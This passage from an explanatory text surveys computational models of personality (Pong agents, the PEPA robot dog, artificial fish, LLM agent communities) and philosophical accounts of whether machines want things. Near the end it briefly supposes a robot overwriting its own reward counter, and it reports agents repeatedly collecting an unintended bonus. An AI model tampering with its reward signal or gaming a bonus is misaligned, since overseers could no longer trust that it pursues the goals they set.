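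Ron Sun and Nicholas Wilson later reproduced many of the earlier experiments on computational models of personality, including work by Read's group, in a different architecture called CLARION. If differently built models can produce the same patterns, we can't use those patterns to determine which model is right about people. This is less of a problem for a designer, since it means there is more than one way to build a trait.

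### Selfish and restrained Pong players

In these models, the designer sets the trait and the program mostly expresses it. With a reinforcement learning agent, the designer sets only the reward, and the agent has to learn behaviour that earns it. *Happiness Pursuit* (Muszyński and Wang, 2017) tests whether this can produce agents with different personalities in the video game Pong, where two players try to bat a ball past each other and the first to score 11 points wins.

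The idea came from Sigmund Freud, who divided the personality into an impulsive id, a moral superego and an ego that mediates between them. The selfish, id-like players earned 1 point of reward for scoring and lost 1 when the opponent scored. The restrained, superego-like players earned most by winning 11 to 10 and taking turns to score along the way. Neither reward depends on an internal variable, so these players are not drive-based agents. The restrained players still have a target, because a large lead is worse for them than a small one.

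All the players used deep Q-networks, like Dulberg's grid agents, and learned from the images on the screen. A player trained on one side of the screen did badly on the other, so Muszyński and Wang trained one of each kind for each side. The training opponent was a simple program with fixed rules. These are the results of 1,000 test games against it:

| Player | Games won | Average lead at the end |
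|---|---|---|
| Selfish, left side | 100% | 9.99 |
| Selfish, right side | 100% | 10.76 |
| Restrained, left side | 16% | −1.69 |
| Restrained, right side | 91% | 4.08 |

The reward clearly made a difference, because both selfish players won by far more than either restrained one. But the two restrained players finished nearly 6 points apart, about the same as the gap between the restrained player on the right and the selfish player on the left. Using the same reward therefore did not reproduce the same character very accurately. With one player of each kind per side, we can't tell how much of the difference between the restrained players came from the side of the screen and how much from chance in training.

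The restrained reward was also harder to learn, because the same shot could be good or bad depending on the score. The restrained players' performance began to decline after about 4 million frames of training, so the researchers used versions saved at about that point. The selfish players trained for the full 10 million frames.

The players' characters changed with the opponent. When the two restrained players met in 100 games, the one on the right won 97 of them by an average score of 10.93 to 3.50, and from those games alone it would not have seemed restrained. Against the selfish player on the left, which had beaten the fixed program by 10 points, the same player won 49 games and lost 51. Testing these players against only one opponent would have misled a designer about their characters.

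Muszyński and Wang also calculated each player's "happiness", defined as where its reward fell between the lowest and highest possible values. Against the fixed program, the selfish players scored about 0.95 and 0.99, and the restrained ones about 0.67 and 0.63. Players that were happier against the program tended to be less happy against each other. The happiest, the selfish player on the right, lost 91 of its 100 games against the selfish player on the left. The researchers suggest that the happier players had adapted too closely to one opponent. Four players are too few to establish this as a rule, but such over-adaptation would explain why the players' characters did not carry over to games against each other.

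### A robot dog with five characters

*PEPA* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) proposes using personality to choose a robot's goals when nobody has given it a task. Its control system runs a four-legged robot with wheels and an arm, and a user describes the robot's character in three sentences. One character, the lazy dog, prefers to rest when it has no instructions, avoids effort on tasks that aren't urgent, and enjoys showing its owner affection. The other characters are playful, cautious, working and curious.

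Once a day, a large language model on a remote computer receives the description, along with records of what the robot did and the results. It writes a lifelong goal for the robot and a few goals for the next day. It also adjusts the personal part of the robot's reward, perhaps by giving rest more weight or adding a penalty for exploring on a low battery. The total reward combines this part with feedback from the environment.

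A second layer chooses the actions. During training, a language model proposes actions, predicts their results and estimates their value, and a search procedure compares the options. This takes several seconds per decision, so the researchers trained a much smaller model to imitate the choices, and that model runs on the robot. The third layer moves the robot, reads its battery and joint temperatures, and records what happened for the next day's review.

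Liu and colleagues ran the robot in an office building, where it used lifts, climbed stairs, expressed emotions and went to recharge. Long trials with a real robot would have been expensive and risky, so they compared the five characters over three days in a simulator. Each action drained the battery, activity heated the motors, and a robot failed if its battery reached zero.

On the first day all five dogs ran out of battery. The language model then revised their goals, and on the third day all five lasted 24 hours and finished with 72 to 100 per cent of their charge. Their behaviour also seemed to fit their personalities better over time. The lazy dog rested in 14.5 per cent of its actions on the first day and 49.8 per cent on the third, while the cautious one never explored. As the playful dog learned to protect its battery, exploration fell from 29.2 to 17.1 per cent of its actions.

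These figures show that the robots became better at surviving and remained different from each other. They are weaker evidence of stability, because three days is a short time and some behaviour changed a lot within it. Liu and colleagues think the robots were developing towards their descriptions. That may be right, but the share of time the lazy dog spent resting on its first day was still a poor guide to the share on its third.

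### Identical situations, different choices

To compare the characters directly, the researchers gave each one exactly the same information and recorded its choice. They did this ten times in each of three situations. The table gives the percentage of trials in which each character chose to rest:

| Character | At home, well charged, in a good mood | Told to explore on a low battery | Asked for affection |
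|---|---|---|---|
| Lazy | 100 | 0 | 20 |
| Cautious | 80 | 20 | 0 |
| Working | 80 | 30 | 0 |
| Playful | 50 | 10 | 0 |
| Curious | 40 | 20 | 0 |

At home with plenty of charge, the characters chose differently, mostly as one would expect. The playful dog spent its other five trials exploring, and the curious dog spent four of its trials thinking. Ten trials are enough to tell only the extremes apart. If two characters had the same tendency to rest, resting counts as uneven as 10 and 5 would come up about 3 times in 100, and counts as uneven as 10 and 8 almost half the time.

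The other situations give less support to the idea of a stable character. Liu and colleagues write that the lazy dog consistently put rest and saving energy first. Yet when it was short of charge and had an order to explore, it went from being the character most likely to rest to being the only one of the five that never rested. When the researchers asked for affection, four characters gave it every time and the lazy dog gave it in eight trials out of ten.

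The paper doesn't report repeatability, but we can estimate it roughly from the counts by scoring a rest as 1 and any other choice as 0. In the situation at home, the variance between characters is about 0.042 after an allowance for chance, and the variance within them is about 0.18, so repeatability is 0.042 ÷ 0.222, or about 0.19. In the low-battery situation it is about zero, because the characters differed no more than expected by chance. This measure is crude because it doesn't distinguish between the other kinds of action. It also covers repeated choices at a single moment, so it can't show whether the differences would last for weeks.

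A likely reason for the pattern is that a direct order or request gave the robot little opportunity to express a preference. According to its description, the playful dog should rest when its battery is low, but in eight of ten trials it explored as ordered. Differences between people are also harder to see when everyone is following the same instruction. A user would learn more about a robot's character by watching what it does when nobody has asked it for anything.

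### Whether drives or descriptions did the work

PEPA has the components of a drive-based agent, including a battery to keep charged and a reward that can differ between individuals. But its designers varied three sentences of text and had a language model infer what they implied, rather than varying a drive and watching a trait appear. The lazy dog's description already included a preference for resting when it had no instructions, so the model had little to infer.

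The two household robots with different company weights would behave identically once their needs were met, but PEPA's characters differed most when they were well charged and in a good mood. Different weights on battery charge can't easily explain that. Preferences taken from the descriptions can, because a preference for exploring or lying down can affect behavior even when every need is met.

In PEPA, the battery level at which each character changes its behaviour is the closest thing to a drive setting. By the third day, the playful dog's goals included stopping exploration below 40 per cent, and the working dog's included going home below 25 per cent. These numbers work like Ashby's limits on essential variables, but the language model set them and could change them every night. It had already raised the playful dog's limit from 35 per cent after the robot nearly ran out of charge. A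 person could set the limits by hand to find out whether they are enough to produce a difference in character.

Liu and colleagues conclude from the identical situations that the personal rewards capture meaningful differences. The experiment can't separate the effect of the rewards from that of the description, because the description also shapes the daily goals, which go into the prompt that guides the choice of action. A cleaner test would give the numerical rewards that the language model wrote for the lazy dog to a learning agent without access to the description or the goals. If that agent also rested more than others in several situations, the rewards would be enough to produce the trait.

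The researchers compared PEPA with a single large language model that handled everything from the description to each action. Like PEPA, this model survived for 24 hours on the third day, but it needed about 320 calls a day to a remote computer, each taking more than 25 seconds. PEPA needed one call a day and chose actions in 0.15 seconds. A small language model running only on the robot lasted less than three hours. The comparison is a good argument for dividing the work between PEPA's layers, but it measured survival and speed, so it doesn't show whether the rewards made the characters more distinct.

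Language models can play a described character convincingly, at least in writing. *Applying psychometrics to large language model simulated populations* reports on a study in which simulated people answered a standard questionnaire on six personality traits. Their answers can be statistically reliable, and more detailed biographies went with more consistent answers. But the simulated people did not fully reproduce the structure of human personality, and they tended to give socially desirable answers. The researchers concluded that it was not meaningful to attribute genuine traits to language models. In their view, the models reproduce stereotypes of personality learned from language.

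That conclusion applies to PEPA only in part. A robot that spends half its actions resting is doing more than answering a questionnaire, and the definition of personality as lasting differences in behaviour allows those differences to come from a written description. If the lazy dog were reliably lazier than the others for months and in many situations, it would have a personality in this sense, but that would still be poor evidence that personality comes from drives.

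### Which systems meet the whole definition

None of these systems has yet met all three parts of the definition. All of them can produce individuals that differ, which is the easiest part because the designer can build in the differences. Making the differences last is also easy if the settings never change, as with the two thermostats set to 18 and 22 degrees. Keeping a difference in behaviour recognizable is hard when the agent learns and its circumstances change.

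Among the older programs, Aldous probably comes closest to having a personality, since its versions had fixed settings and responded consistently to unfamiliar objects. But a trait such as boldness in fish or sociability in robots requires a stable ranking of several individuals, which consistency within one program doesn't establish. Psi-theory and Read's network can represent lasting differences, but they have mostly been compared with human behaviour. The Pong players and PEPA's characters were tested more directly, and some differences were large while others shrank or reversed in a new situation.

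The sociable robot would test the theory better than any of them, and it would not be hard to simulate. An experimenter could give each of twenty agents one of two weights for company, let them learn in different houses, then swap the houses and compare the agents at equal levels of need for several weeks. Each weight would have to be given to several agents, because the restrained Pong players ended up so far apart on the same reward.

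## Differences between agents that nobody set

The two restrained Pong players had the same reward but finished almost 6 points apart, a difference nobody intended. If agents with the same drives regularly become different individuals, a designer who chooses the drives determines only part of their character.

### Eight artificial fish

Zebrafish that grow up among fish of one colour pattern later prefer companions with that pattern, whatever they look like themselves. McGraw, Lee and Wood (2023), in *Parallel development of social preferences in fish and machines*, built a virtual copy of the experiment that showed this. They raised four blue and four orange artificial fish, keeping each colour group in a separate small white cup.

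Each fish saw through a 64-by-64-pixel camera on its head and could swim forward or turn about 2 degrees per step. It learned with PPO, the algorithm that Yoshida and Metoyer also used. Its only reward was curiosity, measured by its world model's prediction error. Like Merrick's game characters, these fish were not drive-based agents in the strict sense, but all eight had the same built-in reward. After a million steps of training, the researchers froze the networks so the fish could not learn any more.

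They then tested each fish alone, 1,000 times, in a tank with a shoal of its own colour and a shoal of the other colour. Both shoals made the same swimming movements and stayed in place. The score was the share of time that the fish spent near the familiar colour, so a fish with no preference would score 50 per cent. All eight preferred their own colour, but five spent more than 90 per cent of their time with it and the other three only 55 to 63 per cent. (The reported average of 85.9 per cent is slightly too high to match these figures. Even if the five had never left their own colour, the average would be about 85.)

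The fish had the same learning algorithm, network design and settings, and the two cups differed only in the colour of the fish. Fish in the same cup differed only in the random starting strengths of their network connections and in what happened to them during training. McGraw and colleagues describe the result as "personality differences".

### How a small difference grows

In most machine learning, the programmer chooses the training examples, but an agent that moves around partly chooses its own because its actions determine what it sees next. *Development of collective behavior in newborn artificial agents* (Lee, Wood and Wood, 2021) makes this point about the predecessors of these fish.

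Suppose two orange fish start with random networks, and one happens to turn left a little more often. In its first episode, the turn brings its companions into view. Other fish are the least predictable things in a white cup, so its prediction error rises and it earns more reward. PPO makes the preceding actions more likely, so the fish sees its companions more often. With practice, it learns to tell an orange fish from a white wall and steer towards it, which makes its companions easier to find next time. Meanwhile, the second fish has been facing the wall, so it has earned less reward, practised less, and starts the next episode slightly behind.

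The other fish are learning too. A fish that stays in the middle of the group has others all around it, while one at the edge has to look for them. McGraw and colleagues suspect that such group dynamics gave each fish different opportunities to learn, but they did not test this. An experimenter could test it by training some fish on recordings of what another fish saw and did, so that their own actions did not affect their experience. If those fish turned out more alike, the feedback between action and experience would be the likely cause of the differences.

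A simple calculation shows how much such feedback can do. Suppose that the household robot spends each evening with either the boy or his grandmother, who satisfy its need for company equally well. It gets better at approaching whoever it has sat with before, so its chance of choosing the boy is

chance = (1 + evenings with the boy) ÷ (2 + all evenings so far)

On the first evening, the robot has a 1/2 chance of choosing the boy. If it chooses him, the chance rises to 2/3, and after a second evening with him it is 3/4. Over 100 evenings, every total from 0 to 100 evenings with the boy is equally likely. Among many identical robots, about one in five would therefore spend more than 80 evenings with him, and another one in five fewer than 20. If past choices didn't affect later ones, each evening would be a coin toss, and almost every robot would spend between 35 and 65 evenings with him. The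 preference also lasts, because after 100 evenings one more choice changes the chance by less than one percentage point.

All of these robots could still get their 120 minutes of company a day. A set point works against differences in how much of something agents get, since an agent that falls short has a reason to seek more, but it doesn't prevent differences in how they get it. Robots with identical drives should therefore differ mainly in their habits, such as whose company they keep. Similarly, Merrick's game characters took up different trades.

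### A lasting difference or an accident of training

Training runs that differ only in their seed rarely give exactly the same result, and researchers usually average out the variation. One of Metoyer's 20 agents solved its task despite having the reset, but that alone would not make it conscientious, because a difference counts as personality only if it lasts and appears in more than one situation.

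The fish kept their differences over 1,000 trials, but this is to be expected because their networks were frozen, so each fish's trials measured the same unchanging program. McGraw and colleagues don't report testing the fish again after further learning. They also expect that fish whose curiosity stayed active would probably not develop a preference for their own group, because they would keep looking for something less predictable. Ending the learning has a parallel in nature, since young birds form a lasting attachment to their companions during a short period after hatching. But the experiment can't show whether such differences would survive in an agent that goes on learning, as a household robot would.

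A second test partly meets the other requirement. The researchers put all eight fish in one tank and measured the distance from each fish to the others. Every fish stayed closer to fish of its own colour, and individuals again differed by more than chance would explain. But the researchers do not report whether the fish with the strongest preference in the first test also had the strongest in the second. A fish's distance from the others also depends on whether they approach it.

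The three fish that scored close to 50 per cent may have been worse at steering or recognizing colours, rather than less sociable. An experimenter could check this by testing how well they find something other than fish.

### Ten copies of one language model

In *Spontaneous Emergence of Agent Individuality through Social Interactions in LLM-Based Communities* (2024), Takata, Masumori and Ikegami tried to make agents develop individual differences through conversation. They placed ten agents on an empty 50-by-50 grid. All ten used Llama 2, a language model that Meta released in 2023. The agents started without memories or assigned personalities and differed only in their identifying number and position.

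At each step, an agent wrote a message to any other agents within five squares, rewrote a short summary of its situation, and chose a move. Some agents began to mention caves, hills and hidden treasure that did not exist on the grid, and these inventions spread to their neighbours.

The researchers gave every agent a 93-question version of the Myers-Briggs test before the first step and after the hundredth. The test sorts people into 16 types with four-letter names. At the start, nine agents were INFJ and one was INTJ. At the end, four were ISTJ, three were ENTJ, and the other three each had a type that no other agent had.

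The letters exaggerate the change because the agents' starting scores on three of the four scales were close to 50 per cent, so a few different answers could change a letter. The researchers did not repeat the final test later, so we don't know whether an agent would have kept its type for another hundred steps. But they ran the simulation ten times at each of several message ranges, and more types appeared when the agents could exchange messages than when they could not, which is some evidence that conversation contributed.

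The fish diverged because experience changed the connections in each one's network. The ten language-model agents all used the same unchanged network, and experience instead changed each agent's summary, which could be at most 256 tokens long, or about 200 words. Without that summary, an agent would differ from its starting state only in its position.

A written memory can still make a large difference to behaviour. In *Reproducible Social Structure Emerges From Free-Form Interaction Among LLM Agents*, Alisch, Murthy and colleagues (2026) studied 50 agents, each with a written persona and a memory it wrote for itself. The researchers swapped either memories or personas between ordinary agents and a strongly authoritarian one. Either swap moved an agent's results on a set of personality tests about 60 per cent of the way towards the donor's, and swapping memories had a slightly larger effect.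 All twenty pairs included the same authoritarian agent, so the figure might differ for milder characters.

The same researchers ran their world ten times from the same starting conditions. The agents talked to many others at first and then mostly to a few regular partners, and some of the same pairs formed repeatedly. Pairs that formed in at least five of the ten worlds were 2.7 times as common as expected from chance and each agent's general sociability. However, those agents had different personas from the start, and this excess appeared in only one of the configurations tested. Repeating the run would still suit Takata's agents well. If agent 3 became an ENTJ in most repeats, its number or position would be a likely cause. If its type varied between repeats, the cause would be chance and the history that followed from it.

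### Agents with needs or a budget

In *環境との相互作用によるLLMエージェントの継続的な個性創発* ("Continuous emergence of individuality in LLM agents through interaction with the environment"), Fujiyama, Orihara and colleagues (2025) gave language-model agents something to look after and let them live in a simulated environment without an assigned task. Most agents formed clusters and some stayed alone. The two groups differed in their survival rates, the direction of their talk and how their personalities changed. This comparison can't show whether being in a cluster changed the agents or whether existing differences led some agents to join clusters.

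Live Science's *AI can develop personality spontaneously with minimal prompting* reports on work led by Masatoshi Fujiyama that used Maslow's hierarchy of needs (bodily needs, safety, social needs, esteem and self-actualization). The chatbots differed in their opinions and behaviour when given psychological tests and hypothetical scenarios. Fujiyama takes this to suggest that decisions based on needs encourage humanlike personalities better than roles written in advance. However, describing a need to a language model in words does not by itself give the model a drive.

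Masumori and Ikegami, who worked on the ten-agent simulation, later worked on a more ambitious project, *OpenLife* (Masumori, Doi and colleagues, 2026), which ran six agents on the open internet for about twelve weeks. Every call to the language model used up some of an agent's budget, and an agent that ran out would count as dead. The budget resembles one of Ashby's essential variables, though no reward depended on it. None of the agents earned enough to keep going, so the researchers gave them an allowance of 15 dollars a day.

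The researchers tested whether the agents became distinguishable by converting their writing into lists of numbers, so that texts with similar content were close together. They calculated a *silhouette score*, which compares a text's average distance from the same agent's other texts with its average distance from the texts of the most similar other agent. If these distances are 2 and 4, the score is (4 − 2) ÷ 4 = 0.5, and if they are equal, it is zero. The score for work that agents did on their own initiative rose from near zero in early April to a peak in mid-May, and was still well above its starting level in June. The score for conversation stayed near zero throughout.

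By then one agent had composed more than a thousand pieces of music and another had written a book of essays, so their texts were unsurprisingly easy to tell apart. Masumori and colleagues say the score reflects each agent's concerns and behaviour, "not a stable personality".

The six agents also ran on four different language models. In *Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks*, Wilson, Dang and colleagues (2026) ran agents on a social network for a week and changed one part of the set-up at a time. When only the model changed, the average message was 92 words long with Gemini 2.5 Flash and 216 with Claude Opus 4.7. Changing only the file that described the agent's personality had a larger effect, with averages from 9 to 261 words. In *OpenLife*, the agents could rewrite that file. The score near zero in April suggests that the different models were not enough to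 make the agents distinct at first. But the *OpenLife* researchers also rewrote the agents' instructions and added software during the run, so the later rise could have several causes.

*Self-Emergence Agent Architecture* (Xiaoyang Liu, 2026) compares identical agents with a control group. Its main result involves no language model. Each of five simulated agents is always in one of four states, called calm, alert, impulsive and pessimistic. Each also has an "experience need", three numbers that start out the same for every agent. If the behaviour in a state suits this need, a signal makes the agent more likely to enter that state again. Over 30 runs of 600 steps, the five agents settled on an average of 2.8 different dominant states between them. In the control group, the same signal never changed the probabilities, and no agent settled on a dominant state.

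This is good evidence that feedback can turn small differences into large ones, as with the robot and the boy. It is not evidence that identical needs lead to different characters, because each agent's need drifted randomly in its own direction. The agents also did not influence each other's needs or learning, so their divergence was not social. When Liu made each agent's dominant state count against it halfway through a run, all 150 agents switched to another, half of them within 152 steps. Liu later gave the finished profiles to a language model, which described itself differently for each one, but this shows only that the model can put a profile into words.

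### Characters that the model already contains

A language model learns from text by and about an enormous number of people, real and fictional. To continue a text well, it has to write in character as whoever is speaking. If two copies of a model start to behave differently, they may have formed new characters, or they may be playing different characters that the model had already learned.

*Where is the Mind?* (2026) hypothesizes that the space of a model's possible dispositions has stable regions, each corresponding to a coherent persona. These regions are like valleys on a hilly surface, where a slight push determines which of the existing valleys a ball rolls into. In the same way, an early message about hidden treasure might be enough to move an agent towards the persona of a bold leader or a careful follower.

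Consistent with this, Takata and colleagues found that ENTJ was the most common type at every message range, including when agents exchanged no messages. If conversation alone had formed the characters, the same type probably would not have been the most common without it. Chetan Jaiswal, a computer scientist quoted by Live Science, made a similar objection to the work on needs, calling the result "a patterned profile created using training data".

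An agent that only selects a character can still meet the definition of personality, but this weakens the claim that needs and experience produced the character. A useful control would be to give fresh copies of the model unrelated memories of the same length. If these copies fell into the same types in the same proportions, the original agents' needs and experience would have done little more than select one of those types for each agent.

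The artificial fish do not have this problem, because their networks started with random connections and never processed any human text. In that respect, the eight simple fish are better evidence of new individual differences than the more articulate agents, even though the articulate agents' differences are much easier to describe.

### A test with identical drives

None of these experiments shows that identical drives lead to lasting personalities. A better experiment could simulate forty household robots with the same set points, the same drive formula and no language model. It would need forty because a small group gives only a rough estimate of how much individuals differ. If scores follow a bell curve, the true spread could be about 0.7 to 2 times the spread measured in eight robots, but only about 0.8 to 1.3 times the spread measured in forty.

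The experimenter could make four copies of each of ten random starting networks and raise all forty robots separately in identical houses. If robots with the same starting network turned out more alike than robots with different ones, the starting connections would matter. Chance events during the robots' lives would better explain the differences if copies of the same network varied as much as robots with different networks.

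The robots would then take the same tests every month for half a year, with equal levels of charge, temperature and company, and with their learning left on. Some tests should use situations that were absent from training, such as a visit from a stranger or a move to an unfamiliar flat. Repeatability should be calculated across months, because repeated trials on one afternoon would mostly measure the same policy. The experimenter should also record whom each robot seeks out and how it approaches them. If the robots regulate themselves well, all forty may average close to 120 minutes of company, so minutes of company alone would not show how they differ.

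## Whether such an agent really wants anything

Even if forty robots raised in identical houses developed lasting characters, we would still not know whether they want company. An experimenter can measure how much time a robot spends near people and what it will give up to get there. Some philosophers think wanting is nothing more than sufficiently regular behaviour of this kind. Others think the robot's history matters too, or that only something that can die can want anything.

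### Purpose as feedback

*Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow, 1943) argues that some machines have purposes. According to Pickering's *The Birth of Cybernetics*, the essay grew out of Wiener and Bigelow's wartime attempt to build a device that would predict where an enemy aircraft would be by the time a shell reached it.

Rosenblueth and colleagues start with a person picking up a glass of water. The person chooses the result and not the individual muscle movements, so the researchers regard the purpose as a physiological fact and not just an observer's interpretation. Purposeful behaviour usually depends on negative feedback, in which an agent keeps correcting its movement according to how far it still is from the goal. A snake's strike is an exception, because it is over before the snake could correct it. Some machines are purposeful by construction, such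 as a torpedo that homes in on a ship, because signals from the ship keep correcting its course. A clock is not, because its movement is orderly but has no final state to reach, and neither is a gun, because it can fire at nothing as well as at a target. Rosenblueth and colleagues found no difference in kind between animals and machines in this respect.

The household robot easily meets this standard, because the gap between its charge and 80 per cent affects what it does until the gap closes. In one way, it is a better example than the torpedo. The 1943 essay defines a goal as a relation to another object or event, and critics later asked how this could apply to someone looking in the fridge for milk that isn't there, since absent milk sends no signals. The robot's error signal comes from its own battery, so it can search for its dock even if somebody has taken it away.

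In *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines*, John McCarthy (1979) argues that describing a machine in mental terms is legitimate when the description gives the same information about the machine as it would about a person. The description is useful when it helps people understand, predict or repair the machine. His simplest example is a thermostat, which he says can believe that the room is too cold, too hot or OK, and has the goal that the room should be OK.

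McCarthy admits that nobody needs terms like "belief" to understand a thermostat. But when the upstairs of his house became too hot, he could use them to ask whether the upstairs thermostat wrongly believed the rooms were cold, or whether the furnace's thermostat was wrong about the water. Neither was mistaken. The controller tried to turn off the hot water but couldn't, because a valve had stuck.

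Daniel Dennett developed a similar idea in essays collected in *The Intentional Stance* (1987). We could try to predict what the household robot will do from the currents in its circuits, or from its design, assuming that everything works. It is often easier to assume that the robot wants to charge and believes the dock is in the hall, then work out what a sensible agent would do in its place. Dennett calls this the *intentional stance*. He holds that anything whose behaviour we can reliably predict this way, over a wide range of situations, really has beliefs and desires, and that there is no further fact to discover.

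He thinks wants are real, not a convenient fiction. People can order shares by telephone, by letter or in many other ways that have little in common physically. An observer who could predict the movement of every particle but did not see that these were all ways of buying shares would miss a real pattern.

### Whether this makes wanting trivial

Futility Closet's *Hot Air* (2024) quotes the philosopher John Searle, who asked McCarthy what his thermostat believed and was told about the three beliefs. Searle called McCarthy's claim his favourite exaggerated claim for computers. The serious objection is that if even a thermostat wants something, we learn very little about a robot by saying that it wants company.

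McCarthy partly anticipated this. He prefers the explanation that ascribes the fewest beliefs, so he ascribes none to a stone, which does nothing. He also ascribes mental qualities one at a time, not as a package called a mind. His thermostat has no opinion on who won the battle of Waterloo and no beliefs about its own beliefs. On this view, it is easy to justify saying that an agent wants something, but saying so implies little else about the agent.

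The philosopher Jonathan Bennett suggests a stricter test in *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*. An animal seeks food in many ways and in response to many different sights and smells. No single chemical explanation covers exactly these cases, but saying that the animal wants food identifies what they have in common. One simple mechanism explains everything a thermostat does about the temperature, so we lose nothing by not saying that it wants anything.

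In *Folk-Psychological Explanations*, Bennett uses the thermostat to illustrate the bare structure of wanting, in which a system does what it "thinks" will bring about what it "wants". He denies that a vending machine described by the philosopher Ned Block has even this structure. The machine sells a Coke for a dime. After someone inserts a nickel, it needs only one more nickel, and Block compared this state to a desire for a nickel. But the machine does nothing to get the second nickel. An internal variable shown on a robot's display would not be a want either if it never changed what the robot did.

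A robot that always took the same path to the same dock when an alarm sounded would do badly on Bennett's test. It would do better if it could also find a charging plate in the attic, wait for somebody to open a door, or put off a trip upstairs to save charge, because its need for energy would then connect actions that otherwise have little in common. By this test, wanting is a matter of degree. The 2025 review *Towards origins of virtual artificial life* describes a related scale, proposed by Levin and Davies, that runs from systems that somebody has to control in every detail to systems that need only a high-level instruction.

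The test is a fairly good answer to the triviality objection. But it applies only to what an agent does now, so a robot that had learned all its routes to the charger would get the same result as one whose programmer had written them in advance.

### Goals acquired by learning

Fred Dretske thought this difference mattered because he wanted beliefs and desires to cause behaviour, not only to help an observer predict it. Butlin (2022), in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, illustrates this account with a bird that learns to eat red pellets. Seeing a red pellet puts the bird's visual system in a certain state. When the bird pecks at the pellet, the taste rewards it, and learning connects that state to pecking. The connection forms because the state indicates red pellets. For Dretske, the state has now become something like a belief that a red pellet is there, and what it indicates helps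 explain why the bird pecks.

In *Explaining Behavior* (1988), Dretske treats a basic desire as a state that makes some outcome rewarding, as hunger makes food rewarding. A homeostatic learner has such a state, because its energy deficit determines how much reward it gets from a meal.

Dennett objected that it was unclear why learning had to make the connection, when evolution or a designer could make the same one. Butlin replies that without a learning requirement, thermostats and even plants would count as agents. The scarlet gilia, for example, changes the colour of its flowers at the height of summer, so something inside it must track the season. But he admits that this is not a full justification. The requirement is also awkward because, if Dretske is right, the mouse that escapes from birds through an innate circuit is not performing an action, although most people would say that it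 wants to get away.

Butlin agrees that an agent must learn, but thinks that Dretske's account still counts too many systems as agents. AlexNet, a neural network from 2012, learned to sort images into 1,000 categories. During training, a certain pattern of activity came to indicate pandas and to cause the output "panda", which is all that Dretske requires. But AlexNet does not seem to pursue anything. It performs a function, as a heart does without being an agent.

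What AlexNet lacks is any way to learn that one output can be useful for reaching something later. Its answer to one image has no effect on the next image, and its training tells it the correct answer each time. In reinforcement learning, an action changes the next situation, and the feedback does not identify the best action. Many algorithms adjust their estimate of an action's value by a fraction of this error:

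error = reward + γ × (value of the best next action) − (old estimate)

Suppose that walking to the hall uses a little of the household robot's energy and gives a reward of −1, but docking from the hall has a value of 7. With γ at 0.9 and an old estimate of 2, the error is −1 + 6.3 − 2 = 3.3. The robot therefore raises its estimate for walking to the hall, although the walk itself made its drive worse. It learns to walk there because the walk makes docking possible. Butlin argues that a system is an agent if and only if it produces some of its outputs through a learning process that is sensitive to this kind of usefulness. Such a system has the goal of obtaining more reward over time.

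Most of the simulated agents described earlier meet this condition. Butlin excludes programs that only solve bandit problems, because choosing an arm does not normally change the situation. But in Yoshida's experiment with moving food, each meal changed the agent's energy and therefore what it should do next. For Butlin, an agent can still qualify if its network is frozen after training, because its outputs still result from the right kind of learning.

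Two robots can therefore behave identically even though only one is an agent, because their histories differ. If engineers trained a second robot to copy the first one's recorded actions, Butlin would call the first an agent and the second a mimic. Philosophers also imagine a "swampman", a perfect copy of a living adult that forms by chance in a swamp. Butlin accepts that it would not be an agent at first, because it has no history of learning. The verdict is less clear for LeCun's design, in which the robot trains its own habits to copy plans it made earlier.

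Some accounts set a higher standard. Butlin (2023), in *Reinforcement learning and artificial agency*, argues that systems that use a model of the environment to search ahead can do something that deserves to be called acting for reasons. *Agency as a functional kind* (2026) holds that the essential property of agency is the ability to model the outcomes of one's possible actions. An agent that plans its trip to the dock would meet this standard more clearly than one that had only learned which actions usually bring reward.

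In *Three Faces of Desire* (2004), Timothy Schroeder argues that to desire something is to treat it as a reward, meaning that representing it contributes to the signal from which the brain learns. A desire usually also moves us to act and pleases us when it comes true, but he considers neither essential. Somebody can therefore want a football team to win without being able to do anything about it. If he is right, the household robot wants a charged battery, cool motors and company, because its readings of these produce its reward. It would not want the dock or the blue rug for its own sake, however reliably it approaches them.

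However, the reward depends on the robot's count of minutes near people, so it is unclear whether the robot wants company or a higher count. If it would overwrite the count as soon as it could, it seems more accurate to say that it wants a higher count. The objection that the account is trivial also still applies, though less strongly, because a program of a few dozen lines can learn from a reward. Butlin would reply that he is describing only minimal agency. He says that having a goal in his sense is not the same as having a goal in mind, as a person can.

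### The designer's purpose

A common objection is that the purpose still belongs to whoever built the machine. In *Computers that want things*, James Meek (2025) discusses AlphaGo, the program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016. Meek, who played Go badly as a student, says that he and Lee both want to play, whereas AlphaGo "learned Go and played it because it was told to".

Butlin reports that in 1993 Dretske concluded from his requirement that genuine artificial intelligence was impossible, because whatever is artificial comes from a designer and not from learning. Butlin finds this surprising, since Dretske had already discussed artificial networks that learn. But a designer can fix what counts as reward and leave the agent to learn everything else, as the makers of drive-based agents do.

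The usual reply is that we did not choose our basic drives either. In *Reinforcement learning*, Haas introduces the subject to philosophers by asking how a baby plover learns to survive by hopping around. Evolution determined what would hurt or satisfy the bird, but we still say that its hunger is its own.

Dennett made the point with a story about someone who wants to live into the twenty-fifth century and has his body frozen inside a robot. The robot must find energy and avoid danger for hundreds of years without him, and he gave it all its goals for his own benefit. Dennett argues that if this means the goals are not really the robot's, then our goals are not really ours either, because natural selection built us as survival machines for our genes.

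A designer's intention does not by itself prevent a drive from belonging to the animal that has it. Shepherds deliberately bred border collies to herd sheep for the shepherds' own benefit, yet few people who have watched a collie at work would deny that it wants to herd. This is a problem for the argument that the plover's goals are its own because evolution, unlike an engineer, has no purposes, so there is nobody else they could belong to.

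A better version of the objection is that the designer's purpose explains everything the machine does, so there is no need to mention a goal of its own. This is true of a clock, but not of Metoyer's agents, which kept picking up objects to collect a fixed bonus. Metoyer designed the bonus, but nobody wanted that behaviour, so to explain it we have to mention what the agents had learned to obtain.

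AlphaGo has the goal of winning by Butlin's conditions, since in training it learned moves because they led to wins. But Meek may still be right about AlphaGo, because nothing in the program makes it start a game. A drive-based agent has more of what Meek finds missing, because its recurring needs give it a reason to act without being asked.

### A body at risk

The philosopher Hans Jonas replied to the 1943 essay in "A Critique of Cybernetics" (1953). He distinguished between serving a purpose, as a torpedo does, and having one. Feedback connects a sensor to a motor, but Jonas argued that in an animal, a concern for how things turn out comes between perception and movement. He traced this concern to metabolism. An animal's body lasts only because the animal constantly replaces the material it is made of, so it has to act to go on existing, while a torpedo can sit in a warehouse without needing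 anything.

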